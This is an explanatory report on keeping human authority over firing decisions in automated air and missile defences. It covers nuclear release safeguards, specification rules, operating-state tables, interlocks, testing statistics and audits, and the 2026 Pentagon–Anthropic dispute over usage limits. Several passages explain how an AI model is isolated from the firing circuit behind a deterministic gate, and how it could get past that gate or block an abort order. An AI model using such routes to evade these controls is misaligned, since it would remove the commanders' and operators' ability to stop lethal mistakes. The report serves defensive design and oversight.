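The bigger worry is probably that crews will fail to switch back. In the raid with 5,000 real threats, switching to automatic prevents 50 hits and loses 10 aircraft, for a net gain of 40. Each later period with 20 real threats spent in automatic loses 10 aircraft and prevents 0.2 hits, for a net loss of 9.8. Four such periods almost cancel the gain, so on these figures a permanent requirement for consent beats the setting if crews stay in automatic for five or more quiet periods per great raid.

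Whether real crews do anything like this is an empirical question. Scharre reports that the operator in one of the 2003 Patriot losses either didn't know or had forgotten that the battery was set to fire automatically, but one case can't establish how often this happens. An automatic mode that expires unless somebody renews it might also address the problem, and would be less restrictive than a ban.

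### Nuclear release, the firmest case

Nuclear weapons come closest to making human release a hard constraint. Many American nuclear weapons have permissive action links, which are coded locks that prevent a crew from arming the weapon without a code from higher authority. The two-person rule also requires two authorised people for critical steps. These measures stop unauthorised use, but the president still has sole authority to order a launch.

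U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence law, makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. The section protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. It also covers checks that a message comes from the command authorities, which matter because a human who carries out a forged order is no safeguard. The section contains no penalty or enforcement procedure, so human control still depends in practice on the locks and procedures.

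Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting*, 2024). China's official summary included the same point, according to Dawn's *Xi says China ready to work with Trump administration for ‘smooth transition’*, which also noted that nuclear arms talks between the two countries had stalled. The statement doesn't define human control or provide any way to check it. It was probably easy to agree on because neither leader wanted to give up the decision.

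The invented comparison helps to explain why a hard constraint makes sense here. One mistaken nuclear launch could be worse than almost any loss that a delay might cause. Real occasions for launching are also extremely rare, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. A country with missile submarines at sea can wait and still retaliate. (Land-based missiles are an awkward exception, because an attack might destroy them first, which puts leaders under pressure to decide within minutes.)

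In the best-known example of human judgement in this field, Soviet warning computers indicated in September 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought that a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, and reported a malfunction. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' launch warnings. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and Scharre notes that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack. The operator of a ship's gun, however, usually has neither the few minutes Petrov had to think nor any use for his knowledge of how wars start.

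Very little of the nuclear case applies to shooting down missiles. Real threats may come in the hundreds, waiting means losing the chance to respond, and a correct shot kills nobody. The two-person rule could still be useful for the switch to automatic fire, as long as either person could switch back alone. This would add a few seconds of delay per raid instead of per missile.

In air defence, the closest equivalent to nuclear release is shooting at a crewed aircraft from a nuclear-armed rival during a crisis. Such shots are rare and irreversible, they could start a war, and the defending crew often has time to check before firing. Requiring human approval for them would weaken the defence relatively little, even as a hard constraint, if the same ship could still fire automatically at any missile the aircraft launched. But the system would have to distinguish the aircraft from the missile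 before applying the right rule, and one of Patriot's friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 began when it classified a friendly jet as a missile.

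## How is release authority written into a system?

Somebody has to turn the rule a government or commander chooses into something engineers can build. The Department of Defense's 2023 directive makes an under secretary responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for every non-AI part of an autonomous weapon, but it doesn't list the requirements. Those parts include the switches, radio links and firing circuits through which people keep or lose control.

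The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) predates the current directive but has more engineering detail. It sets out safety principles for uncrewed vehicles, vessels and aircraft. The guide is advisory and mostly uses the word "should", though it calls for programmes to record any departure and the engineering reasons for it. It does not cover crewed warships, but the engineering problems are much the same.

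### From a phrase to a requirement

"Meaningful human control" is often proposed as a standard for autonomous weapons, but *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes it as closer to a philosophy of control than to a theory anyone can act on. Designers still have to translate it into the tasks, roles and abilities of particular people.

Military phrases can be just as vague. The US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026 contrasts current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", with future ones in which AI initiates actions "with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV. The second phrase could describe a launcher that fires unless a supervisor presses stop or one that fires and then displays what it hit, since a human monitors both.

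A usable requirement specifies a device, a condition and an observable result. An example is "The launcher shall keep power off the firing circuit until it receives an approval for the track it is about to engage." A requirement such as "The operator shall exercise judgment" is not usable because it specifies none of these.

The table gives an invented specification for a defence against missiles and drones at an airbase.

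| Question | Example answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who may authorise a shot? | The fire-control officer on duty |
| Against which targets? | One numbered radar track in manual; missiles and drones approaching the base in automatic |
| In what area? | Within 8 km of the runway, except the civilian flight path to the north |
| For how long? | 20 seconds for one track; 30 minutes for automatic mode |
| Who may change the mode? | Only the commander may switch to automatic; anyone on the crew may switch back |
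| What if the link fails? | No new engagements |
| What if the operator fails to respond? | The same as for a failed link |

If the specification leaves out one of these answers, a programmer will supply it, perhaps without noticing, because the software has to do something when, for example, an approval is an hour old.

The guide distinguishes a "command entity", a human with authority over the system, from a "control entity", which operates the system and may be a human or software. Its main principle on firing accepts either human consent or the control entity's consent combined with criteria that an operator has set or verified. Software can therefore give the "consent", so a specification that requires human release has to state that a person gives it.

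### The rule for a person in the loop

> Fire **only if** an approval exists, **and** it is valid, **and** it has not expired, **and** it names this target.

"Only if" means that every shot must meet the rule's conditions, but the system may still hold fire when they are met, for example because a friendly aircraft is crossing the line of fire.

An *approval* is a message recording that a person decided to allow the engagement, so silence doesn't count as one. The approval is *valid* if the person had the authority to give it, nobody has withdrawn it, and no earlier shot has used it up. If the crew wants to fire two interceptors at one missile, the approval has to cover both shots.

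An approval *expires* at a set time. The Department of Defense guide recommends expiry times that suit the mission. In the earlier example of a missile 30 seconds from impact, an approval could expire at second 18, because an interceptor launched after that would arrive too late.

*This target* is the hardest term to define. A radar computer gives each track a number, and it can swap the numbers when two objects cross. An operator might approve track 41, a drone, and find three seconds later that number 41 belongs to a helicopter. The approval should also record the target's position, speed and heading, and lapse if the track breaks, merges with another or makes an impossible jump.

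When an operator approves fire on a group of targets, the software can store the approval as a list of tracks. If the list contains ten drones and an eleventh appears, the launcher needs a new approval to fire at it. If the software instead stores the approval as "everything in this part of the sky", the approval covers the eleventh drone and anything else that flies in.

### The rule for a person on the loop

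> The system may fire only if an authorised person has switched on this mode, the target is within the approved class, area and time, the console has shown the operator this engagement, and the veto window has closed with no veto received.

The *mode* condition requires a person with the right authority to have switched on automatic fire. The *class* condition limits fire to the kind of object the commander approved, such as missiles. The *area* and *time* conditions limit where and for how long automatic fire may continue. If the system cannot check a condition, for example because its navigation has failed, it should treat that condition as unmet. Otherwise, a navigation failure would remove the area limit.

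The rule must require that the veto window has closed before the launcher fires. Without that condition, a launcher could fire a millisecond after displaying the target and still comply, because no veto had arrived.

The veto also has to arrive in time. In the earlier example, the window runs from second 8 to second 12. If the warning takes half a second to reach a remote console and the veto takes half a second to travel back, the supervisor has from second 8.5 to second 11.5 to respond, or 3 seconds instead of 4.

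Software can record that the console displayed an engagement, but not that the operator understood it. Designers could make the operator acknowledge each warning before the launcher fires, but that would put the operator back in the loop. A regular prompt could check that somebody is at the console without making the launcher wait, but it would not show that they had seen a particular warning.

The guide's principle on firing is weaker than this rule. It doesn't require the system to show anyone each engagement or wait for a veto, and one of its examples treats launching the vehicle as authorisation to fire later. Other principles call for an abort function, but they qualify the operator's ability to abort with "if appropriate and feasible". A contractor who wants real supervision has to add the missing requirements.

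### Operating states and the moves between them

The two rules apply in different modes, so the system also needs rules for switching between modes. The Department of Defense directive defines an *operating state* as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which in practice records what the system is currently set to do. A *state transition matrix* describes which states can lead to which others.

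An invented defence might have four states:

- In **safe**, no power reaches the firing circuit.
- In **manual**, the system fires only under the in-the-loop rule.
- In **supervised automatic**, it fires only under the on-the-loop rule.
- In **halted**, the system has cut power to the firing circuit and cancelled every approval after a fault, a lost link or an order to stop.

| From | To safe | To manual | To supervised automatic | To halted |
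| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | – | Person | Never | Person or system |
| Manual | Person | – | Person (commander) | Person or system |
| Supervised automatic | Person | Person or system | – | Person or system |
| Halted | Person | Never | Never | – |

The system can reduce its own freedom to fire, but only a person can increase it. When the commander's 30 minutes run out, for example, the system drops from supervised automatic to manual by itself, and it can't go back without the commander.

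After a halt, people have to take three separate steps to restore automatic fire: from halted to safe, from safe to manual, and from manual to supervised automatic. This gives them a chance to find out what went wrong. But a false fault alarm during a raid could leave the base undefended for perhaps half a minute, so a designer might reasonably allow a direct return from halted to manual.

In this table, the system can enter supervised automatic only from manual, so the entry for that transition determines whether the limit on automatic fire is a hard constraint or a configurable setting. If the entry is "never" and only an outside authority can edit the table, the system cannot reach automatic fire. If the entry is "commander", automatic fire is a setting that the commander can turn on.

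A change of state that is missing from the table can bypass these safeguards. For example, a computer that loses power might restart in its previous state and go straight into automatic fire without any human action. The guide recommends that the system start up in a safe state with weapons disabled. It also recommends that the system reject any command that is invalid in its current state and tell the operator at once.

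Software updates can add states too, such as a maintenance mode with its own firing test. Under the directive, testing is required to identify new operating states, and changes to the matrix may require new operational testing of the whole system. Changing "never" to "commander" should also count as a material change under the counter-drone memo that ExecutiveGov reported, and so allow a new safety review, even if the launcher looks the same.

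### Where to enforce the rule

US military safety engineers have a standard order of preference for dealing with hazards, which the guide repeats. They prefer a design that removes the hazard, then design changes that reduce the risk, then protective devices, then warnings, and finally signs, procedures and training. A rule about who may fire can be enforced at several of these levels.

Training is cheap, and a trained operator can handle cases no designer foresaw. But the machine will still fire if the operator forgets or ignores the rule.

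A **software parameter**, such as a line that sets automatic fire to "off", stops the machine from firing on its own. Its strength depends on who can edit it. A technician may be able to change it in seconds, an update may overwrite it, and a fault in the same computer may bypass it. The Washington Examiner piece calls for "hardcoding" human control, and how secure that control would be depends greatly on whether this means a parameter or something more robust.

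A **separately authenticated command** moves the check out of the computer that proposes the target. The operator's console digitally signs each approval with a secret key that the fire-control computer doesn't have. The launcher can verify the signature but can't produce one. If the signed message includes the target, the expiry time and a serial number, nobody can alter it undetected or reuse an old approval.

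The guide recommends at least two such messages, one to arm the weapon and one to fire it, sent in the right order and triggered by separate actions. They should not both originate on the platform that launches the weapon. But the control entity may be software, so a program could send both. Two messages protect against an accidental signal, but ensuring that a human authorizes release also requires a key that only a person can use.

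Authentication also can't establish that the person was entitled to approve the shot, because someone with a stolen key or an officer disobeying orders can still produce a valid signature. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, for AI agents in general, current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not whether anybody validly granted the authority.

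A **physical interlock** cuts power to the weapon, as the Fire Inhibit Switch does on an Aegis ship. The guide recommends isolating this power until somebody intends to fire, and gives the example of a defensive system that detects a false radar image. With the power isolated, the system can't launch anything in response.

An interlock is much harder to bypass by accident or over a network, but it can't distinguish a missile from an airliner. Once someone turns the key, it no longer blocks fire at any target. It can also jam in the off position when the ship needs to fire. It is probably most sensible to use an interlock to control whether the weapon can fire at all and signed approvals to control what it can fire at, with training for the cases that neither covers.

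### Keeping the AI model outside the firing circuit

An AI model can find, track and classify targets without being connected to the trigger. It sends a proposal to a small, fixed program that checks the in-the-loop rule. Only this program, here called the gate, can send power to the firing circuit. The guide calls such a check a "deterministic checkpoint", meaning one that always gives the same answer to the same input. It also says that AI should not control the engagement and firing functions.

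The logic is simple:

> Fire = (the model proposes a shot) **and** (the gate finds a valid approval)

If there is no valid approval, the second part is false, so the whole expression is false whatever the model proposes. This holds even if the model has misread the radar, been tampered with by an enemy, or been retrained last week. Engineers can therefore establish that the model can't fire without approval by examining only the gate, which may be a few hundred lines of code, rather than predicting the behaviour of a model with billions of parameters.

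This works only if the model can't bypass the gate. It must not have access to the signing keys, the state table, the clock that determines when approvals expire or the trigger wiring. The guide recommends physical as well as functional separation for software that affects safety, and describes a ground vehicle that runs its stability checks on a different processor from its autonomous navigation. It also says the operator's abort function should be separate from the AI, possibly with its own command channel. Otherwise the model could block the order to stop. Liu and Xu argue that a system whose algorithms overrule human corrections defeats the purpose of human control.

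The gate is less independent of the model under the on-the-loop rule. If it relies on the model's classification to check whether the target is a missile, it won't catch a wrong classification. The gate can still enforce the mode, the time limit and the veto by itself. To enforce the target class, it needs information that doesn't come from the model, such as measured speed and height or readings from a second sensor.

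Even under the in-the-loop rule, the gate guarantees only that a person approved the shot. An operator misled by a wrong label may sign an approval that the gate correctly accepts. The gate also does nothing about a real missile that the model fails to report.

### When the link or the operator goes silent

Suppose a launcher protects a base with 300 people, and its supervisor sits at a console 10 km away. During a raid, the radio link between them fails. If the launcher holds fire, missiles may hit the base, but if it keeps firing, nobody can stop it from shooting down a helicopter bringing in the wounded.

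A carelessly written on-the-loop rule makes this choice by accident, because no veto can arrive over a dead link and the launcher therefore fires. One remedy is for the console to send an automatic "no veto" message at the end of each window, and for the launcher to hold fire unless it receives that message. This delays firing by the time the message takes to travel, which is half a second in the earlier example.

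An enemy may have caused the silence by jamming the link. If the launcher always holds fire when the link is lost, an enemy can disable the base's defences by jamming it. If the launcher always continues, jamming removes the supervisor, and the enemy may hope that the launcher then hits a friendly aircraft. Jamming is also evidence that an attack is under way, so an approaching track is more likely to be hostile. But the launcher may not be able to tell jamming from a broken antenna.

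Under the guide, a system that unexpectedly loses contact for a set time should move to a safe state. It should not select and engage targets that no operator had already selected, and earlier approvals should expire. The Senate's HALO bill would write a similar limit into law. A launcher built this way could finish the engagements a person had approved before the link failed, but would not engage new missiles.

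However, a system can be in a safe state while its weapons are armed. The guide defines a safe state as one with acceptable risk in the circumstances, and gives the example of armed weapons, which are unsafe in storage but safe when the system is engaging a target. For a base under attack, an instruction to move to a safe state therefore leaves open the main question of whether the weapons should stay armed. Designers can also choose the wrong safe state. In another of the guide's examples, an uncrewed boat with a snapped steering cable entered its preset safe state and went round in circles until it ran out of fuel.

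It is often best to reduce the chance that a launcher loses contact with its operator and has no one to take over. A fixed base can use a buried cable as well as a radio. The commander can also name a second operator close to the launcher who takes over if the first loses contact. Under the guide, the outgoing operator in a normal handover should keep control until the incoming one confirms. This isn't possible if the outgoing operator's console is dead, so the specification has to define beforehand when the second operator may take control without the normal handover.

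If these measures fail, the commander could authorise a short period of fire without supervision. For example, the launcher might be allowed to fire up to four interceptors in 90 seconds, and only at tracks that are faster than 450 knots and on course to hit the base. The minimum speed would protect the helicopter, but it would also let most small drones through.

This arrangement needs a fifth operating state that the system would have to enter by itself, whereas in the four-state table the system can never increase its own freedom to fire. The commander would have agreed to the exception only in advance, and the launcher would be out of the loop for those 90 seconds. Under US policy, it might then lose the exemption for operator-supervised defences and need senior review.

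The case for continuing is much weaker for an uncrewed boat with nobody nearby to protect. Holding fire risks losing the boat, while a mistaken shot may kill a pilot. In peacetime or a tense standoff, losing the boat is clearly better. In a long war, a navy that keeps losing boats to cheap jammers would have a strong reason to reconsider holding fire.

An operator who faints or abandons the console causes the same problem even when the link works. The console keeps reporting "no veto" because nobody is there to press the button. The guide recommends that systems detect when their operator is performing badly and alert the commander. In the airbase specification, an operator who fails to answer a prompt counts as a lost link.

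Restoring contact creates another hazard because outdated messages may then get through. Suppose the operator approves a shot at second 10, the link fails before the message arrives, and the launcher receives it at second 40. By then, the track number may belong to a different object. The guide recommends limiting how long undelivered messages remain valid, and the expiry time in the in-the-loop rule does this for approvals. The system should still obey a delayed order to stop, because doing so is usually much less dangerous than ignoring it.

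## How can anyone verify that the human really holds the authority?

A rule that requires human release can fail in three ways. The launcher may fire without the required approval. It may wait for approval, but the operator can't tell a helicopter from a drone in the time available. Or the launcher and crew may both pass their tests, but the unit then runs the system in automatic mode while reporting that it is in manual. Engineers can check for the first failure in a laboratory, while testers need trained crews to check for the second. Auditors, allies and other governments have to look for the third, and they mostly depend on evidence from the unit's own side.

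### Does the mechanism work?

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive requires verification and validation of the hardware and software in every weapon it covers. Verification checks that engineers built what the specification describes, and validation checks that the result serves its intended purpose. The weapon must also go through developmental testing, which helps engineers find faults, and operational testing under realistic conditions. Testers must account for an enemy who adapts and look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. These requirements apply however the department buys the weapon.

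After the first operational trials, any change to the weapon must go through "appropriate" checks that critical safety features have not degraded. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. If an update creates a new operating state, that state needs its own tests, as the Pentagon's director of operational testing directs. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its surroundings, such as a new civilian flight path, that call for more testing.

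The word "appropriate" leaves a lot to the testers' judgment. They are unlikely to want to repeat a live firing because a programmer changed the colour of a warning, but the colour may matter to an operator who has four seconds to notice it. Automated tools can rerun thousands of checks on the launcher's software overnight, but they can't detect whether an operator will miss the warning.

Formal proof can verify the software that controls firing better than testing can. An engineer describes the program as a mathematical model and states a property, such as "power never reaches the firing circuit without a valid, unexpired approval for this target". Another program then checks whether any sequence of events can violate that property.

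A model of the gate, the small program that checks approvals in the earlier design, might record which of four operating states the system is in and five yes-or-no facts: whether an approval exists, is valid, is unexpired and names this target, and whether the radio link works. That makes 4 × 2⁵ = 128 combinations, and the checker can follow every permitted move between them. If the designer forgot to cancel approvals when the computer restarts, the checker will find the sequence "approve, lose power, restart, fire", which a human tester might never try.

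However, the proof covers only the model. Engineers still have to show that the finished program and circuit behave as the model does, and a relay can stick closed whatever the program does. The model may also treat checking an approval and closing the circuit as simultaneous, but in the real machine the approval might expire between the two. A proof usually also assumes that the clock is right and that nobody has stolen a signing key.

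The engineer can also prove the wrong property. For example, they could prove that a launcher never fires before its veto window closes, even if that window lasts a tenth of a second, which is too short for a person to react. Proving that the system fires only at missiles would require a mathematical definition of how every missile looks to a radar, which nobody has.

### Can trained people use it in time?

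The Department of Defense lists human error and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of weapon failure, so a test of the machine alone is incomplete. The services must certify that operators have trained to exercise appropriate judgment, but this certification does not measure how often those operators stop a mistaken shot, and the department's directive sets no minimum rate.

Testers could measure this in a trial by connecting the airbase's real console to recorded radar data and cutting the power to the launcher. They would mix genuine threats with false tracks, such as a medical helicopter that the computer has labelled as a drone. The crew would know that false tracks may appear but not when, and the screen must not reveal which tracks are false. The supervisor would succeed if the veto of a false track arrived before the window closed.

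The testers also have to count how many real threats the supervisor vetoes, because otherwise a supervisor who vetoed everything would get a perfect score. This matters even more in manual mode, because an operator who was asleep would never approve fire on a false track.

If the supervisor's true veto rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of stopping all *n* false tracks is *p*ⁿ. A supervisor who stops 90 percent of false tracks has a 5.2 percent chance of a perfect score over 28 tracks and a 4.7 percent chance over 29. A perfect score over 29 tracks therefore supports a veto rate of at least 90 percent at 95 percent confidence. To support a rate of at least *p* at the same confidence, testers need the smallest *n* for which *p*ⁿ is no more than 0.05.

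| Veto rate to support at 95% confidence | Trials with no misses | Trials with one miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Testers have to choose the number of trials and the number of misses allowed before testing starts. If they keep adding trials after each miss until the result looks good, the confidence figures are no longer valid.

The shortest test would also fail most good crews. A supervisor who stops 95 percent of false tracks has only a 23 percent chance of stopping 29 in a row. To support a rate of 90 percent without failing so many good crews, an agency would need a longer test that permits some misses.

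The larger difficulty is independence. Ten false tracks in one simulated raid are not ten separate experiments, because a supervisor who is distracted by a radio call may miss several together. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

> *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *n* is the total number of false tracks, *m* is the number each crew sees, and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a crew are. It is 0 if one miss says nothing about that crew's other tracks, and 1 if each crew stops either all of them or none. Suppose ten crews each see 30 false tracks and *ρ* is 0.2. The 300 trials are then worth about 44 independent ones, which is enough to support a rate of 90 percent but not 95. If no crew misses anything, the results can't reveal *ρ* either, so the testers have to assume a value.

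Realistic tests take longer and need more trials. If a false track appears once in an eight-hour watch, 299 of them take about 100 days of round-the-clock testing. The testers could insert one every few minutes instead, but the supervisor would then expect them and probably do better than on a quiet night with no test in progress. Quiet nights and saturation attacks also need separate samples, because success in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

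Testers could instead insert occasional false tracks during normal operations, much as airport security inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. This would test supervisors at their usual level of attention. But a supervisor dealing with a false track might miss a real drone, and a software fault could let the launcher fire at the false track.

Trials of a practical size are still useful, though they are much better at finding a bad system than at establishing that a good one is 99 percent reliable. Even 20 false tracks might reveal that supervisors regularly misread a label. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown's CSET says human judgment over a military AI system depends on understanding its operating limits through development, testing and training. Operators will find those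 limits hard to learn if they have never seen the system fail.

### What does a legal weapons review check?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges each party to determine whether the use of a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the Department of Defense requires legal reviews before it acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon.

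The lawyers typically ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military target. The answers hardly change for an artillery shell once its design is finished, but for an automatic defence they depend on test results and the mode it operates in. A review could find automatic fire lawful on the open sea but require human approval beside a civilian airport.

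Human approval would then be a legal condition of using the weapon there. But the review happens before the crew deploys, and the lawyers don't check afterwards which mode the crew selects. Neither Article 36 nor the US directive requires governments to publish the results. The directive also doesn't specify whether retraining a classifier counts as a modification that needs a new legal review.

### The counter-drone memorandum

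Secretary Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026, which set the 10-day limit on legal reviews and the ban on repeated safety reviews, speeds up this process for counter-drone weapons. There is a reasonable case for it. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), unauthorised drones have recently surged over US bases, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. Hegseth wrote that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against them.

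The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General had seen a problem too, and warned him in January in *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026). According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the department had already told base commanders that they had discretion to defend their airspace, in a December 2025 policy that replaced about ten older memos. Commanders can't do much with that discretion if they have no approved weapon.

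The September memo includes two other shortcuts, according to ExecutiveGov. If one service or agency has already cleared a component, a use or a test result, others must use its documents to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. If testing suggests the risk is low or manageable, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

Sharing documents makes good sense for the mechanism, because the same firing circuit should behave the same way at every base, but less sense for the crew and the surroundings. A system that passed its trials in an empty desert may encounter helicopters and airliners at its next base. Much depends on whether officials treat a base beside an airport as a different use, which would allow a new safety review.

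Interim approvals carry a statistical risk. Common faults show up early in testing and rare ones late, so a new system can look safe mainly because nobody has tested it for long. Even if supervisors stop the mistaken engagement in all 29 trials of a test, they might still let through nearly one in ten.

ExecutiveGov reports that, under the memo, delivering a system counts as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, with the right training and permissions. If officials take this standard seriously, it could protect the human role better than more paperwork would.

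Hegseth issued a corrected copy, dated 5 November, that removed references to a deputy general counsel for drone programmes, who was to provide legal support and help coordinate reviews before fielding. Vincent reports that completed legal reviews now go to the department's Office of the General Counsel through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates counter-drone work. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. It gives a larger role to a lawyer inside a task force whose main job is to field these defences, although the General Counsel's office still receives the reviews.

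The Department of War Office of Inspector General is at least checking part of the task force's work. Its *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, before the memo, examines how far the services have followed the department's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone systems.

### What have auditors found?

Auditors with security clearances can see much more than the public can. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in December 2025, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). On 14 October 2026, GAO published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon carries out "Responsible AI", its approach to keeping AI systems safe, trustworthy and lawful. The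 Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer sets the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out.

The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one selected project each, and most reported taking at least first steps towards oversight. The projects included tools that identify targets automatically.

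KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the less encouraging answers. Officials on six of the ten projects had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six Responsible AI tenets. Three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously once it was in use.

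Ten selected projects can't give a reliable rate for the other 368. The survey covered military AI in general rather than air defence, it recorded what officials said about their own projects, and some of those projects were at an early stage. "Don't know" doesn't mean that nobody will do the monitoring. But the directive requires a weapon to be retested when it or its surroundings change, and that depends on somebody noticing the change, so a "don't know" from officials close to a project is worrying.

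Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told the reporter that the tenets came in a memo, not a department instruction. They carry more force for weapons than a memo alone would suggest, because the Department of Defense's directive requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with the 2022 strategy that spells out the tenets. Of the 64 efforts planned in that strategy, 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, Military Times reports.

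Few people are responsible for finishing it. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The department's working council on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and during that period four parts of the department reported problems that more collaboration could have eased.

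In August 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer stopped reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary and began reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, according to GAO. That under secretary is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports.

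Three people would struggle to examine 378 projects in any depth, let alone find out which firing mode a particular battery uses at night, so the services have to check that themselves.

### Can an outsider tell which mode is on?

An inspector can count launchers or measure a missile, but the firing mode may be a single value in a computer's memory that doesn't change how the launcher looks. A crew can also change the mode seconds after the inspector leaves.

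An inspector could check the software by computing a short digital fingerprint of the installed program and comparing it with the fingerprint of an approved version. A match would show that nobody had altered the program, if the inspector could trust the machine that produced the fingerprint. But an approved program may contain both modes, and the fingerprint stays the same when the crew switches between them, so a match would not show which mode the crew was using.

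The timing of shots can give evidence that a launcher fires automatically, but not that a person authorizes each shot. A launcher that regularly fires a tenth of a second after a target appears is almost certainly automatic. One that takes six seconds may be waiting for a person, or its software may be programmed to delay the shot.

Logs are more useful. A good log records when the console displayed each track, which key signed the approval and when the weapon fired. Engineers can link the entries mathematically so that nobody can alter an old one undetected. Such a log could expose an operator who approved 500 engagements in a row, each within half a second. It can't show what the operator understood or who used the key.

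A foreign inspector has a worse problem with the log because the inspected state controls the equipment that writes it. The state could supply a false log or leave out a battery. Even an honest government would hesitate to hand over real logs, since they reveal its radar's range and its crews' reaction times. It might share them with an ally, but almost certainly not with a rival.

In a **demonstration**, the crew shows visitors that the launcher holds fire until somebody approves a shot. This is good evidence that the system has a working manual mode, but very little evidence about which mode the crew will select during a raid.

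Declarations are the easiest form of evidence to produce and the weakest. The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons, for instance, included no way for either side to check the other's compliance. A declaration still gives officers a public standard to cite when they object to an order, and it makes a violation more embarrassing if a leak or an accident investigation exposes it.

Governments can withhold information about their oversight, as the Pentagon has done with its senior reviews of particular weapons. In 2023, an official told DefenseScoop that reviews under the new rules had begun but indicated that the details were classified. The working group that supports these reviews consists entirely of government employees and serving military personnel. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, but outsiders can't use a weapon's review as evidence without knowing whether it took place.

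Outsiders can check a physical limit much more easily than a setting. If a launcher has no circuit that allows automatic fire, inspectors can examine it, attach a tamper-evident seal and return later to check the seal. They would also have to rule out a second circuit, and the owner would have to let them look inside. Other states therefore have a realistic chance of confirming a hard constraint, which is an advantage over a setting however well commanders use it.

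However, the defence would lose its automatic mode, even in a saturation attack. A navy is unlikely to accept this for the guns that protect its ships from missiles. Acceptance is easier to imagine for a sentry gun that guards a border against people, where the military need for automatic fire is weaker and the objection to it is much stronger.

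## Can a supplier of AI models insist on human release authority?

A company that sells an AI model can make human approval of each shot a condition of sale. But it has few ways to enforce the condition once the model runs on a military's own computers, and the customer may buy elsewhere or retaliate. The main test so far is the 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models.

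### From a usage policy to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025, the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". That July, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million while both prohibitions were in place.

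In the autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

On 9 January 2026, Secretary Hegseth extended the demand to every contract for AI services. His AI strategy memo, which R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes, told officials to add "any lawful use" language to these contracts within 180 days, by 8 July. It also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took this to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general. Neither US policy nor international law requires a person to approve every shot, so a supplier that accepts the term lets the military decide whether to require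 that approval.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

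In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused the day before the deadline. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and even that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, and promised a smooth handover if it chose another supplier.

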